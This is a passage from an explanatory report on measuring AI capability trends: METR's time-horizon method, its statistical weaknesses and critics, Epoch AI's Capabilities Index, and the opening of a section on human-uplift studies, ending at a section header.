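The correction matters most for six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. Some of the new estimates for these models fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. To test whether the spline was a real improvement, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted it to four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest. The spline predicted better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures, though for most individual models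 the difference could be due to chance. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) had tried splines without success, probably because it fitted a separate one for each model.

The leading models crossed the flat stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, and December 2024, when o1 reached about 40 minutes. Another of Nguyen and Fithian's results makes it less likely that METR's chart exaggerates progress in those years because of the flat stretch. Their method gives each model an ability score, which they can plot without converting it into minutes. After they shifted and stretched these scores to fit METR's axis, the scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match), and more closely than the corrected horizons did.

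A model's ability score depends on its results on every task, and the flat stretch affects only some of them, so assuming a straight line distorts the score only slightly. METR may in effect have been plotting ability and labelling it in minutes. A fixed gain in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on any given task, whether the model is weak or strong. The slope of METR's chart is therefore a reasonable record of the pace of improvement on these tasks, and the flat stretch explains less of the speed-up since 2023 than it first seems to. The minutes are less reliable, because a rise from 4 to 15 minutes corresponds to a very small change in what a model could do.

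Longer tasks could bring the problem back. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue beyond the current maximum task length of about 30 hours, and they warn that checks on a straight-line fit wouldn't reveal a new bend. This risk applies to the much longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026. If difficulty barely rises with length across some of those tasks, a minor improvement could raise horizons from days to weeks, and if it rises steeply, progress would appear to slow.

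### Errors in the human times

Another weakness is that METR treats the human times on the horizontal axis of each fit as exact, although many are based on only a few attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement and uses an expert's estimate instead. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it changed the human times for 26 tasks.

ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons in November 2026 with this uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. When all the times were too long or all too short by the typical difference in speed between two people, the horizons shifted by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10%. A 12-hour horizon could therefore really be 5 or 28 hours. The analysis is a blog post with public code and had drawn no comments when it appeared, but it is easy to verify why the horizons shift so much more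 than the doubling time.

If METR's testers took longer than an ordinary professional would by the same factor on every task, every horizon would be too long by that factor. The doubling time would not change, because it depends on the ratio between horizons and the factor cancels out. But the trend would reach any given length later than measured. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so the delay would be about five months at METR's rate of 131 days per doubling.

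The cancellation fails if the error grows with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests this could happen if METR found stronger testers for its harder tasks. For example, testers might match an ordinary professional's speed on one-minute tasks and work twice as fast on 16-hour tasks, with the advantage growing evenly in between. The recorded times would then run from 1 minute to 16 hours, or 9.9 doublings, while ordinary professionals would need from 1 minute to 32 hours, or 10.9 doublings. The true pace would be about 10% faster than the measured one. If only the longest tasks had exceptional testers, the entire missing doubling would fall on the newest models and distort the recent part of the trend, which people argue about most. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and has asked METR for data on who attempted which task.

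### What the curve can't reveal about reliability

A 50% horizon gives no information about higher success rates until somebody assumes a shape for the whole curve. In 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher, observed that a very simple shape fitted METR's data well. An agent's risk of failure is the same for every minute of human time that a task contains, so its success rate decays like a radioactive substance:

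success rate = 2^(−human time / half-life)

The half-life is the same as the 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour would solve half of the one-hour tasks, a quarter of the two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of the four-hour tasks. In February 2026 Ord withdrew the idea, because further analysis suggested that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. An agent that got through the first hour would then be less likely to fail in the second. Fergus Hamilton's fits also suggested a falling rate. On a scale where 1 means a constant failure rate and lower values mean a falling one, he found values of 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

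*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that a horizon curve can't support this conclusion, because the points on the curve come from different tasks, not from one task as it gets longer. For example, an invented agent might have a constant risk of failure within each task, with a half-life of 10 minutes on the fragile half of the tasks and 160 minutes on the sturdy half.

| Human time | Success on fragile tasks | Success on sturdy tasks | Average |
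|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | 96% | 73% |
| 20 minutes | 25% | 92% | 58% |
| 40 minutes | 6% | 84% | 45% |
| 80 minutes | 0.4% | 71% | 36% |
| 160 minutes | 0% | 50% | 25% |

The average drops to 50% at a length of 30 minutes, but doesn't drop to 25% until 160 minutes. The decline slows because the longer tasks that the agent still completes are nearly all sturdy ones. The last column alone would wrongly suggest that the agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

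Zhao shows that most of METR's curves can't resolve this ambiguity, even with more data of the same kind. If a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon or less, tasks with constant failure rates can reproduce the curve exactly, and so can tasks whose failure rates rise as the work goes on. Most models meet this condition, since their 80% horizons are typically between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons. This part of Zhao's argument follows from long-established theorems about mixed populations, which demographers use to explain why death rates can seem to level off among survivors.

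A model that succeeds half the time on tasks of some length might have an even chance on each task, or it might always solve half of them and never solve the others. Two runs of the same task would both succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 50% of the time in the second. METR's data are closer to the second case. Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs had the same result for 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% expected from independent runs at the predicted success rates.

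Zhao used this agreement between runs to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task. No model showed clear evidence of a declining rate. For the five strongest models in METR's original data, the estimates suggested a rising rate, as one would expect if mistakes compound. In version 1.1, nine of the ten strongest models show a rising rate on the full set of tasks, but none do on the tasks for which METR timed people. These estimates all assume that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Settling whether the rate rises would take experiments that lengthen the same task step by step.

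The assumed shape of the curve has little effect on horizons near 50% success but a large effect on those near 100%. METR's formula accepts any success rate, so one can calculate a 99% horizon for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumed shape.

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes |
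| METR's curve, slope 0.6 | 2.4 hours | 3.6 minutes |
| METR's curve, slope 0.4 | 1.1 hours | 15 seconds |

The 80% horizons differ by a factor of less than four, but the 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 40, so a trustworthy 99% figure would have to be measured directly. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds more than 99% of the time on tasks of a given length, a tester needs 299 successes with no failures. Since repeated runs of one task usually give the same result, those successes would have to come from about 300 different tasks of similar length. METR's whole set in January 2026 had 228 tasks of all lengths.

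An 80% horizon can refer either to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to one picked at random from all tasks of that length. Jonas Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) gives each task a difficulty of its own in addition to its length, and the two horizons then differ about tenfold. The horizon for a random task is shorter because some tasks are exceptionally hard and lower the average success rate.

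Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, whose results Zhao cites, calculated a figure that is more useful to someone who repeatedly gives an agent the same kind of job. He found that the human time at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four runs of a task is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If the runs were independent, a slope of 0.6 would make it nearly seven times shorter.

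### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to existing benchmarks outside METR's task set. METR could fit the usual curve to benchmarks that publish results for groups of tasks. Others publish only one overall score, which isn't enough to determine both the level and the slope of a curve. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and searched for the horizon that would produce the observed score.

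METR warns that this shortcut can be very inaccurate when the horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people 10 minutes and an agent scores 90%. Its horizon is about two hours if the slope is 0.6 but 27 hours if the slope is 0.3, and the slope can't be worked out from the score alone.

METR found similar exponential trends in the other fields but very different levels. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the example of OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer use. People needed a median of about 112 seconds per task and succeeded on about 73%, while the best systems at the time scored a little over 40%. Assuming METR's usual slope, that score corresponds to a horizon of little more than a minute. By contrast, AI systems could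 quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read. A 12-hour horizon therefore applies to software work, and the same model may have a horizon of minutes or weeks on other tasks.

METR left out benchmarks where human time hardly predicted success. Nguyen and Fithian mention video understanding as one example. Leaving out such benchmarks is sensible, because a time horizon has no clear meaning there. But the published trends therefore cover only fields that suit the method, and the similar pace across those fields may not extend to others.

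### When a fast doubling time means slow progress

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues examined a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026). They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and selected 6,648 tasks that involve text and where a language model might save at least 10% of the time. They wrote 12,078 examples of these tasks and had 41 models answer them. People with experience in the job estimated how long each example would take a person and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the work without edits.

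Mertens and colleagues then fitted the same kind of curve as METR and found that the length of task models could complete doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's 89 days (about 2.9 months) for models released since 2024. But they advise against using their figure as the measure of progress, because success in their data hardly depends on task length. A task ten times as long lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27, compared with 1.08 in their fit to METR's data.

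The effect of the slope on the doubling time follows from a short formula:

doubling time = log-odds lost per doubling of task length / log-odds gained per month

A drop of 0.27 log-odds for a tenfold increase in length is a drop of 0.08 per doubling. With a doubling time of 2.7 months, this means the models gained about 0.03 log-odds a month. The same monthly gain would produce much longer doubling times on steeper curves.

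| Curve | Log-odds lost per doubling of length | Doubling time at a gain of 0.03 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues' labour-market tasks | 0.08 | 2.7 months |
| METR's data, fitted by Mertens and colleagues | 0.33 | 11 months |
| METR's average for a single agent | 0.6 | 20 months |

If the curve were perfectly flat, any improvement would move the horizon by an infinite amount. The comparison with METR also reverses when it uses success rates, because the labour-market tasks have the shorter doubling time but improved more slowly. On METR's tasks, a doubling time of 131 days and a slope of 0.6 imply a gain of about 0.14 log-odds a month, more than four times the gain on the labour-market tasks.

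Mertens and colleagues prefer to report changes in the success rate. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, leading models' success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% to more than 70%. Success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year across task lengths from 5 minutes to 24 hours. Time horizons and success rates give conflicting results even within this study, as the results for stricter quality standards show.

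| Standard for the answer | Share of answers that meet it | Doubling time of task length | Time for the failure rate to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 60% | 2.7 months | 2.2–2.8 years |
| As good as an average worker's | 50% | 2.4 months | 2.3–3.1 years |
| Better than an average worker's | 27% | 1.6 months | 3.2–4.5 years |

Judged by doubling times, progress is fastest at the highest standard. Judged by how quickly failures disappear, it is slowest there.

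When the curve is flat, the time horizon also depends heavily on the success rate chosen. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. With the slope in this study, the 80% horizon would be more than 100,000 times shorter than the 50% horizon, so neither describes the models well. In about half of the 22 job families, the slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In legal work, the models' answers were acceptable half the time, and there is no evidence that longer tasks are harder for them, so a time horizon for a legal AI would be meaningless.

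It is not settled why the two slopes differ so much. METR's set contains many tasks that take a few seconds, but removing the shortest ones changed the slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the estimated task lengths would flatten the curve, but to explain the difference, the estimates would typically have to be off by a factor of 5.5, which is implausibly large. Fitting each model separately didn't make the curves much steeper either. Mertens and colleagues think the nature of the tasks is a more likely explanation, since METR's are mostly software problems with a definite solution.

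The test format may also contribute. The models had to answer in one text of at most 700 words, with all the necessary information in the prompt. They couldn't open files, use software or ask questions, so the study tests language models writing single answers, not agents. This format leaves out much of what makes a long job hard for an agent, such as keeping track of earlier steps and recovering from errors. The results are a strong reason not to compare doubling times between fields, but weaker evidence about how fast agents are improving at office work.

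### Objections to the chart and METR's replies

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* (2026) that the chart reveals almost nothing substantive about AI's effects. He objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR took its human times from a small, biased sample of its staff's peers. METR's own paper supports the first objection, since it lists systematic differences between its tasks and real ones. In METR's tasks, software scores every result, no other agents are involved, and few tasks punish a single mistake or require sparing use of a limited resource. Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, and colleagues may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well.

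METR accepts much of this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of its paper, reported much lower performance on "messier", less structured tasks. METR defends the trend by arguing that the growth rate stays similar when the tasks change. For instance, when it excluded the single-step tasks that take people a few seconds, the growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period.

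Both of Witkin's objections cast more doubt on the length of the time horizon than on its growth rate, for the same reason that errors in the human times do. If agents do five times worse on messy work than on tidy work in every year, the horizon is too long by a constant factor, but the doubling time is right. Messy work affects the growth rate only if the gap between performance on tidy and messy work is changing. In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is widening, because horizons on AI companies' own research tasks have grown more slowly than METR's trend would predict.

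Witkin also rejects METR's cross-domain results, which are the natural reply to his doubts about its task set. In a comment at Transformer, the news outlet that published his article, he points out that many of the human times in those benchmarks are annotators' guesses, that the tasks are no more realistic than METR's own, and that AI companies train their models to do well on all of them. Guessed times mostly affect the level of the estimated time horizons rather than their growth rate. Training for benchmarks is a more serious problem because it could raise every trend line at once, and their agreement would then be weak evidence of general progress.

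Targeted training is easier when a benchmark has few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by shash42, METR's data contained only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range where the leading models of 2025 had their horizons. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could train for them, even by accident. One commenter granted that single readings are noisy and easy to game, but argued that they add to six years of earlier data and similar trends elsewhere. Lee quotes METR's David Rein as saying that METR really means it when it calls the measurement "extremely noisy."

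In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus responded to the excitement over Claude Mythos Preview's reading in May 2026. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had earlier criticised the design of the tasks, but here he focuses on the 50% success threshold. He argues that reliability has been generative AI's main weakness and that a chart based on 50% success can't show whether reliability is improving. He also disputes that Mythos Preview exhausted METR's tasks, since plenty of room remains at 80% or 95% success. The arithmetic supports him. With a slope of 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about three hours and a 95% horizon of about half an hour, both well within the range of METR's tasks.

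However, METR's 80% horizons can't fully take over that role. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that they aren't measured independently of the 50% horizons. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, its level and its slope, so it can't fit the top and the bottom separately. If an agent starts to solve some very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, and the agent's 80% horizon can fall even though it does no worse on short tasks. That could partly explain why Claude Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR says a more flexible curve would be better, but it hadn't adopted one, partly because the 80% figure began as a robustness check and partly because it wanted an easily understood method.

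People fail at METR's longer tasks too, so a 100% success rate isn't the obvious standard for agents. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes replacing the fixed success rate with human reliability. It fits a success curve to METR's human testers and defines the horizon as the task length where the agent's curve crosses theirs. The agent is more reliable than a person up to that length. On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months at a fixed 50% success rate over the same period.

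The faster figure has the same flaw as the 2.7 months of Mertens and colleagues. Suppose the agent's log-odds fall by 0.6 per doubling of task length and the testers' by 0.4. An improvement of 0.6 log-odds moves the 50% horizon by one doubling, but it moves the crossing point by 0.6 / (0.6 − 0.4), or three doublings. The closer the two slopes are, the farther the same improvement moves the crossing point, and if they were equal there would be no crossing point. The crossing point is useful for judging whether an agent has caught up with people, but its doubling time is a poor measure of how fast the agent is improving.

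None of these disputes affects how well an exponential curve fits the past, but a good fit doesn't make the curve's predictions reliable. Moss fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's version 1.1 data and found that they fit the existing readings about equally well but give very different predictions. An exponential trend and a faster one can both be consistent with all of METR's measurements, so the data alone can't establish whether the doubling time will hold or keep shrinking.

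## Indices that combine many benchmarks

Calculating a time horizon requires data on how long humans take to complete tasks, which is hardest to get for the long tasks that separate today's best agents. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't need this data. Epoch AI calculates the index from models' scores on dozens of ordinary benchmarks and gives each model a single number, such as 126 for GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5. The index is therefore cheaper to produce and much broader than the time horizon, but its points don't correspond to a familiar unit such as hours. Its usefulness for measuring the pace of improvement depends on how Epoch AI constructed the scale.

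### Linking tests that no single model spans

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method. Epoch AI wrote the paper with researchers at Google DeepMind, which also funded it, but has full rights over the index. For each pair of a model and a benchmark, the formula is

log-odds of the score = slope × (ability − difficulty)

This is the item-response formula again, applied to a model's overall score on a benchmark rather than its answers to individual questions, which many benchmarks don't publish. A benchmark's slope depends on how much its questions vary in difficulty. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty separate models sharply within a narrow range of ability, while questions of varied difficulty cover a wide range less precisely.

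The paper fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. A program searched for the abilities, difficulties and slopes whose predicted scores came closest to the real ones. The fit didn't use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

In the earlier example, A scored 50% on an easy benchmark, B scored 90% on it and 20% on a hard one, and C scored 50% on the hard one. The calculation there assumed a slope of 1 for both benchmarks, but in practice the slopes are unknown too. If the easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, A's ability is 0 and B's is 2.2. C's ability depends on the hard benchmark's slope.

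| Slope of the hard benchmark | Its difficulty | Gain from A to B | Gain from B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

All three rows fit the four scores perfectly. If the models appeared a year apart, progress accelerated in the first row and slowed in the other two. A fourth model that took both tests could show which row is right. If it scored 95% on the easy benchmark, it should score 27%, 35% or 53% on the hard one, depending on the slope. One shared model is enough to link two tests when their slopes are known, but estimating the slopes takes more shared models. For this reason, Epoch AI generally requires at least four benchmark scores before it rates a model.

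### What the points mean

The scores determine the abilities except for the scale's zero and unit, which are arbitrary. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. *Scale constraints*, a text on item-response theory, compares choosing a unit with choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The original paper set the zero and unit by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The published index stretches and shifts the scale so that these two models score 130 and 150, so one original unit equals about 24 points.

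The index assigns scores of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. These values are arbitrary, so GPT-5 is not 15% more capable, just as 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C. Annual rates also depend on this choice. The two models appeared about 13½ months apart, so by definition the index rises at 17.7 points a year between them. If GPT-5's score had been set at 170, every rate would be twice as high. But the ratio between two rates would stay the same, and a claim of acceleration depends only on that ratio.

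Stretching the scale unevenly can change the ratio. In April 2024 the leading models scored about 127 points, and the index rose 1.85 times as fast after that date as before it. Counting every point below 127 as 1.85 points would remove the acceleration without changing any model's rank.

The formula gives a reason to reject that scale, because it assumes that a given gain in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of a model's score on the same benchmark, whether the model is weak or strong. On the altered scale, a benchmark with scores on both sides of 127 would need two slopes. Equal differences on the original scale therefore have a definite meaning within the statistical model, and Epoch AI says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150.

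The data only weakly support the assumption of an S-shaped curve. When *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaced it with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the fit was about as good (R² of 0.868, against 0.864). The choice affects the measured pace of improvement, because going from 90% to 95% on a benchmark takes the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 55% with the straight line, but almost four times as much with the S-shaped curve. *General capability*, an essay on scales for AI progress, objects for this reason that the index's intervals depend on modelling assumptions. It compares the index with IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130.

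### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5

The table below shows selected models from the series that Epoch AI calculated with data as of 1 September 2026. Each had the highest score among either reasoning or non-reasoning models when it was released. The two reference models have no interval because their scores are fixed.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Points per year since the row above |
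|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed | 3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 26 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 6 |

Rates of improvement between single models are noisy, especially over a few weeks, but the rise in the second half of 2024 stands out. No model in the series released later in the summer of 2026 beat Claude Fable 5. By late August the record was about 2.5 points below the trend line, though such a gap is normal before a new record. The data end two days before GPT-6 Astra began to roll out.

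Old scores also change because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole scale as new results arrive. The table below compares the September series with an earlier one that ended in December 2025 and included some sparser data from before 2023.

| Model | Data to December 2025 | Data to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-70B | 119.1 | 122.6 |
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 126.2 |
| o1 | 142.3 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.3 |
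| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.1 |

The leading models' scores changed by about a point or less between editions, equivalent to a month of recent progress. This was enough to change their order, as Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points in the earlier edition and trails it slightly in the later one. Scores used to calculate a rate of improvement should therefore come from the same edition.

### Testing for a break in the trend

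According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The analysis covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, but the trend uses only the 17 that set a new record. Epoch AI fitted these 17 points with two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. It tried 5,000 dates for the breakpoint, leaving out the first and last tenths of the period, and kept the date with the smallest squared errors.

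| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |
| Pace before | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Pace after | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Pace after ÷ pace before | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |

The best estimate is thus an increase of 85%, with an interval from 30% to 210%. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, two standard measures that penalise extra parameters. Two lines scored better on both. Epoch AI then drew 2,000 artificial data sets from the record models, and two lines scored better in 90% of them on AIC and in about 80% on BIC.

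*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had already found a break in April 2024, with a ratio of 1.95, slightly below its chosen threshold of two for an acceleration. On artificial data in which progress never sped up, the paper's procedure still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the period. The paper therefore recommends using the procedure to flag possible accelerations, which other evidence should then confirm.

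The April date is odd, because the first reasoning models, which Epoch AI links to the speed-up, didn't come out until September 2024. The date may be early because the two lines were required to meet. In the September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models and didn't force them to meet. On the day o1-mini and o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace. Two connected lines can't reproduce such a jump, so the steeper line has to start earlier to reach the later scores.

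The separate lines rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The fall from 15.5 to 14 isn't evidence of a slowdown, because the earlier figure came from connected lines, which included the jump in the later pace. Epoch AI describes the reasoning models' progress as linear, so there is also no sign of a further speed-up. If equal steps on the index represent equal improvements, the leading models improved at a roughly steady pace from September 2024 to the summer of 2026.

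The evidence that progress got faster is stronger than the evidence that it changed abruptly. The December analysis didn't test a smooth exponential curve, and in Epoch AI's April 2026 comparison of eight curves, some smooth ones did nearly as well as the separate lines. A smooth curve would imply that the pace keeps rising, while separate lines would imply that it rose once and then held steady. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also acknowledges that a real acceleration may be gradual, which a test for a single break isn't designed to detect.

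### How much the index reveals about agents

Most of the benchmarks in the original paper are exams, but ten of the 39 in its tables (38 according to the text) require a model to act over several steps with tools or in a simulated world.

- Software and security: SWE-bench Verified, GSO-Bench, Terminal-Bench and Cybench
- Computer use and office work: OSWorld, OSUniverse and The Agent Company
- Web research: DeepResearch Bench
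- Games: Balrog and the Factorio Learning Environment

A few others are borderline, such as WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code. The rest mostly ask for a single answer to questions about science, mathematics, language or images. The index had grown to 41 benchmarks by June 2026, and in July Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that the index would use seven of the benchmarks Epoch AI had most recently added. Epoch AI had also begun tracking new tests of agentic work and cybersecurity.

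All ten agentic benchmarks date from April 2024 or later, so GPT-4's score probably rests mainly on exams, while recent models' scores reflect more agent work. *General capability* raises the related concern that people design benchmarks in response to the models available at the time. If new kinds of test entered the index just as developers began training models for them, part of the acceleration could come from the change in tests. That change is unlikely to explain all of the acceleration, because the separate mathematics index in Epoch AI's April report also sped up and contains no agentic tests.

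Giving each model a single ability score also assumes that skill in exams and skill in agent work rise together. They largely do, since the formula explains an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of geography from images. If agent skills improved faster than other skills, the general index would understate their pace. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for software engineering, mathematics and cybersecurity, and the software index comes closest to measuring agents.

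The index also rates models more than complete agents. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* left out SWE-bench Verified scores from the many harnesses that developers had built specially for that benchmark. Including them would have made models look stronger in general than they are. However, a company using an agent also benefits from improvements in the harness, and the index mostly misses that progress.

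#### Saturation and targeting

Saturated tests contribute little because a small error in a score near the maximum causes a large error in the estimated ability. If ten ECI points added 1.5 to the log-odds of the score on a hypothetical benchmark, a model at 20% would reach 53% after gaining ten points, 83% after twenty and 96% after thirty. An error of one percentage point in the score would shift the estimated ability by about 0.3 ECI points at 53%, but by about 1.6 at 96%. Faulty questions make the problem worse, as they did on MMLU.

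Adding harder benchmarks lets the index keep measuring new models, but estimates of their difficulty are imprecise at first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that models do badly on most of the newest tests, so there is little information about how hard these are, and the fit probably overestimates their difficulty. The scores of the strongest models therefore depend on old tests that are nearly saturated and new ones that hardly any model can do. The interval for Claude Fable 5 is 6.4 points wide, compared with 2.8 for o1. At 14 points a year, 6.4 points is five and a half months of progress.

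Using many tests offers some protection against training for particular benchmarks. The paper compared models' abilities on nine recent benchmarks that AI companies had reported and ten that they hadn't. Abilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, equal to two or three months of progress, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Dropping benchmarks at random also had little effect on the overall trend, which stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of trials. Neither result rules out training for tests in general, which would raise scores on both groups of benchmarks.

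#### Unreleased models

The recent series includes only publicly released models with enough scores. Claude Mythos Preview, the highest point on METR's chart in May 2026, is missing from the September list. Because the index leaves out unreleased models, it lags behind what AI companies have internally. If the delay were always three months and the pace were 14 points a year, the published record would be 3.5 points too low, but its pace would be right.

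A growing delay is worse for measuring pace. If companies held models back for two months at the start of a year and five months at the end, that year's releases would contain only nine months of progress. The index would rise by 10.5 points instead of 14, wrongly suggesting a slowdown. Globaia reports that when METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026 using Anthropic's own version of the index, METR's estimate was higher than Anthropic's published figure, mainly because it included newer unreleased models.

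### Breadth or a familiar unit

Nguyen and Fithian describe the choice between the two measures as a trade-off. METR measures ability in human time, a unit anyone can understand, but this restricts it to tasks where the time a human takes is meaningful. The ECI relies only on test scores, so it can combine chess-like puzzles, exams and computer use, but the result is harder to interpret. It is also much easier to update, because the calculation takes only seconds once the scores are available.

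Comparing AI models with people doesn't easily show what a point on the ECI means. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post that adds human test-takers, points out that some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models. A single order of difficulty can't fit both, so the post tries a version with four separate abilities, which fits these differences better but no longer gives a single trend.

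Another option is to convert the index into time horizons. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* did this with the original METR data and obtained

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

It estimated the formula's two numbers from about 60% of the models that both measures covered and tested the formula on the rest. The match was good, with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. For GPT-5, with an ability of 2.65, the formula gives about three hours, between METR's two published values of 138 and 214 minutes.

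When the index was launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of about five published points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which matches METR's 131 days for models since 2023. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because the conversion comes from METR's data and both measures emphasize code. Still, their agreement suggests that METR's fast recent pace isn't specific to its 228 tasks.

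In principle, ECI scores could be converted to time horizons even beyond the range where METR's measurements are reliable. Claude Fable 5 scores 12.5 points above GPT-5, which is two and a half doublings from GPT-5's 214 minutes, or a time horizon of about 20 hours. The ends of its ECI interval give 13 and 32 hours. These figures assume that the time horizon still doubles every five points beyond 16 hours, but the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found shows that the relation between human time and difficulty can change with task length. Checking the conversion above 16 hours would require more long tasks with measured human times, an expense the index otherwise avoids.

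## Experiments and field studies of what agents add to human work

Time horizons and benchmark indices describe what agents do on their own. In most workplaces a person still chooses the task, checks the result and does part of the work, so employers want to know how much more their staff get done with agents than without them. This difference is the uplift. For tasks that people time, it is a ratio:

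uplift = time without AI / time with AI

An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, and an uplift of 2 means the work takes half as long. Studies often report the change in time instead. Tasks that take 19% longer with AI have an uplift of 1/1.19, or 0.84, and tasks that take 18% less time have an uplift of 1/0.82, or 1.22.

Uplift is hard to measure because a person can't do the same task for the first time both with and without AI. Comparing a developer's AI-assisted tasks with their other tasks is misleading, since people use AI where they expect it to help. Comparing users with non-users is also misleading, because the most productive people may adopt new tools first. In a randomised trial, tasks or people are assigned to use AI at random. Any other differences between the groups are then due to chance, and the confidence interval shows how much they could plausibly have affected the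 result.

Even a good trial measures uplift only for the people, work and tools in it. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), a case study of AI-assisted programming in a large company, cites a randomised trial with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third big firm. Autocomplete tools, which suggest code as a developer types, raised their productivity by 26% on average, mostly among junior staff. METR tested newer tools in 2025 and measured a slowdown. The two trials studied different people doing different work, so a chart of their results by year would be misleading, because uplift would seem to fall from 1.26 to 0.84 while AI models improved greatly.

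### METR's 2025 trial

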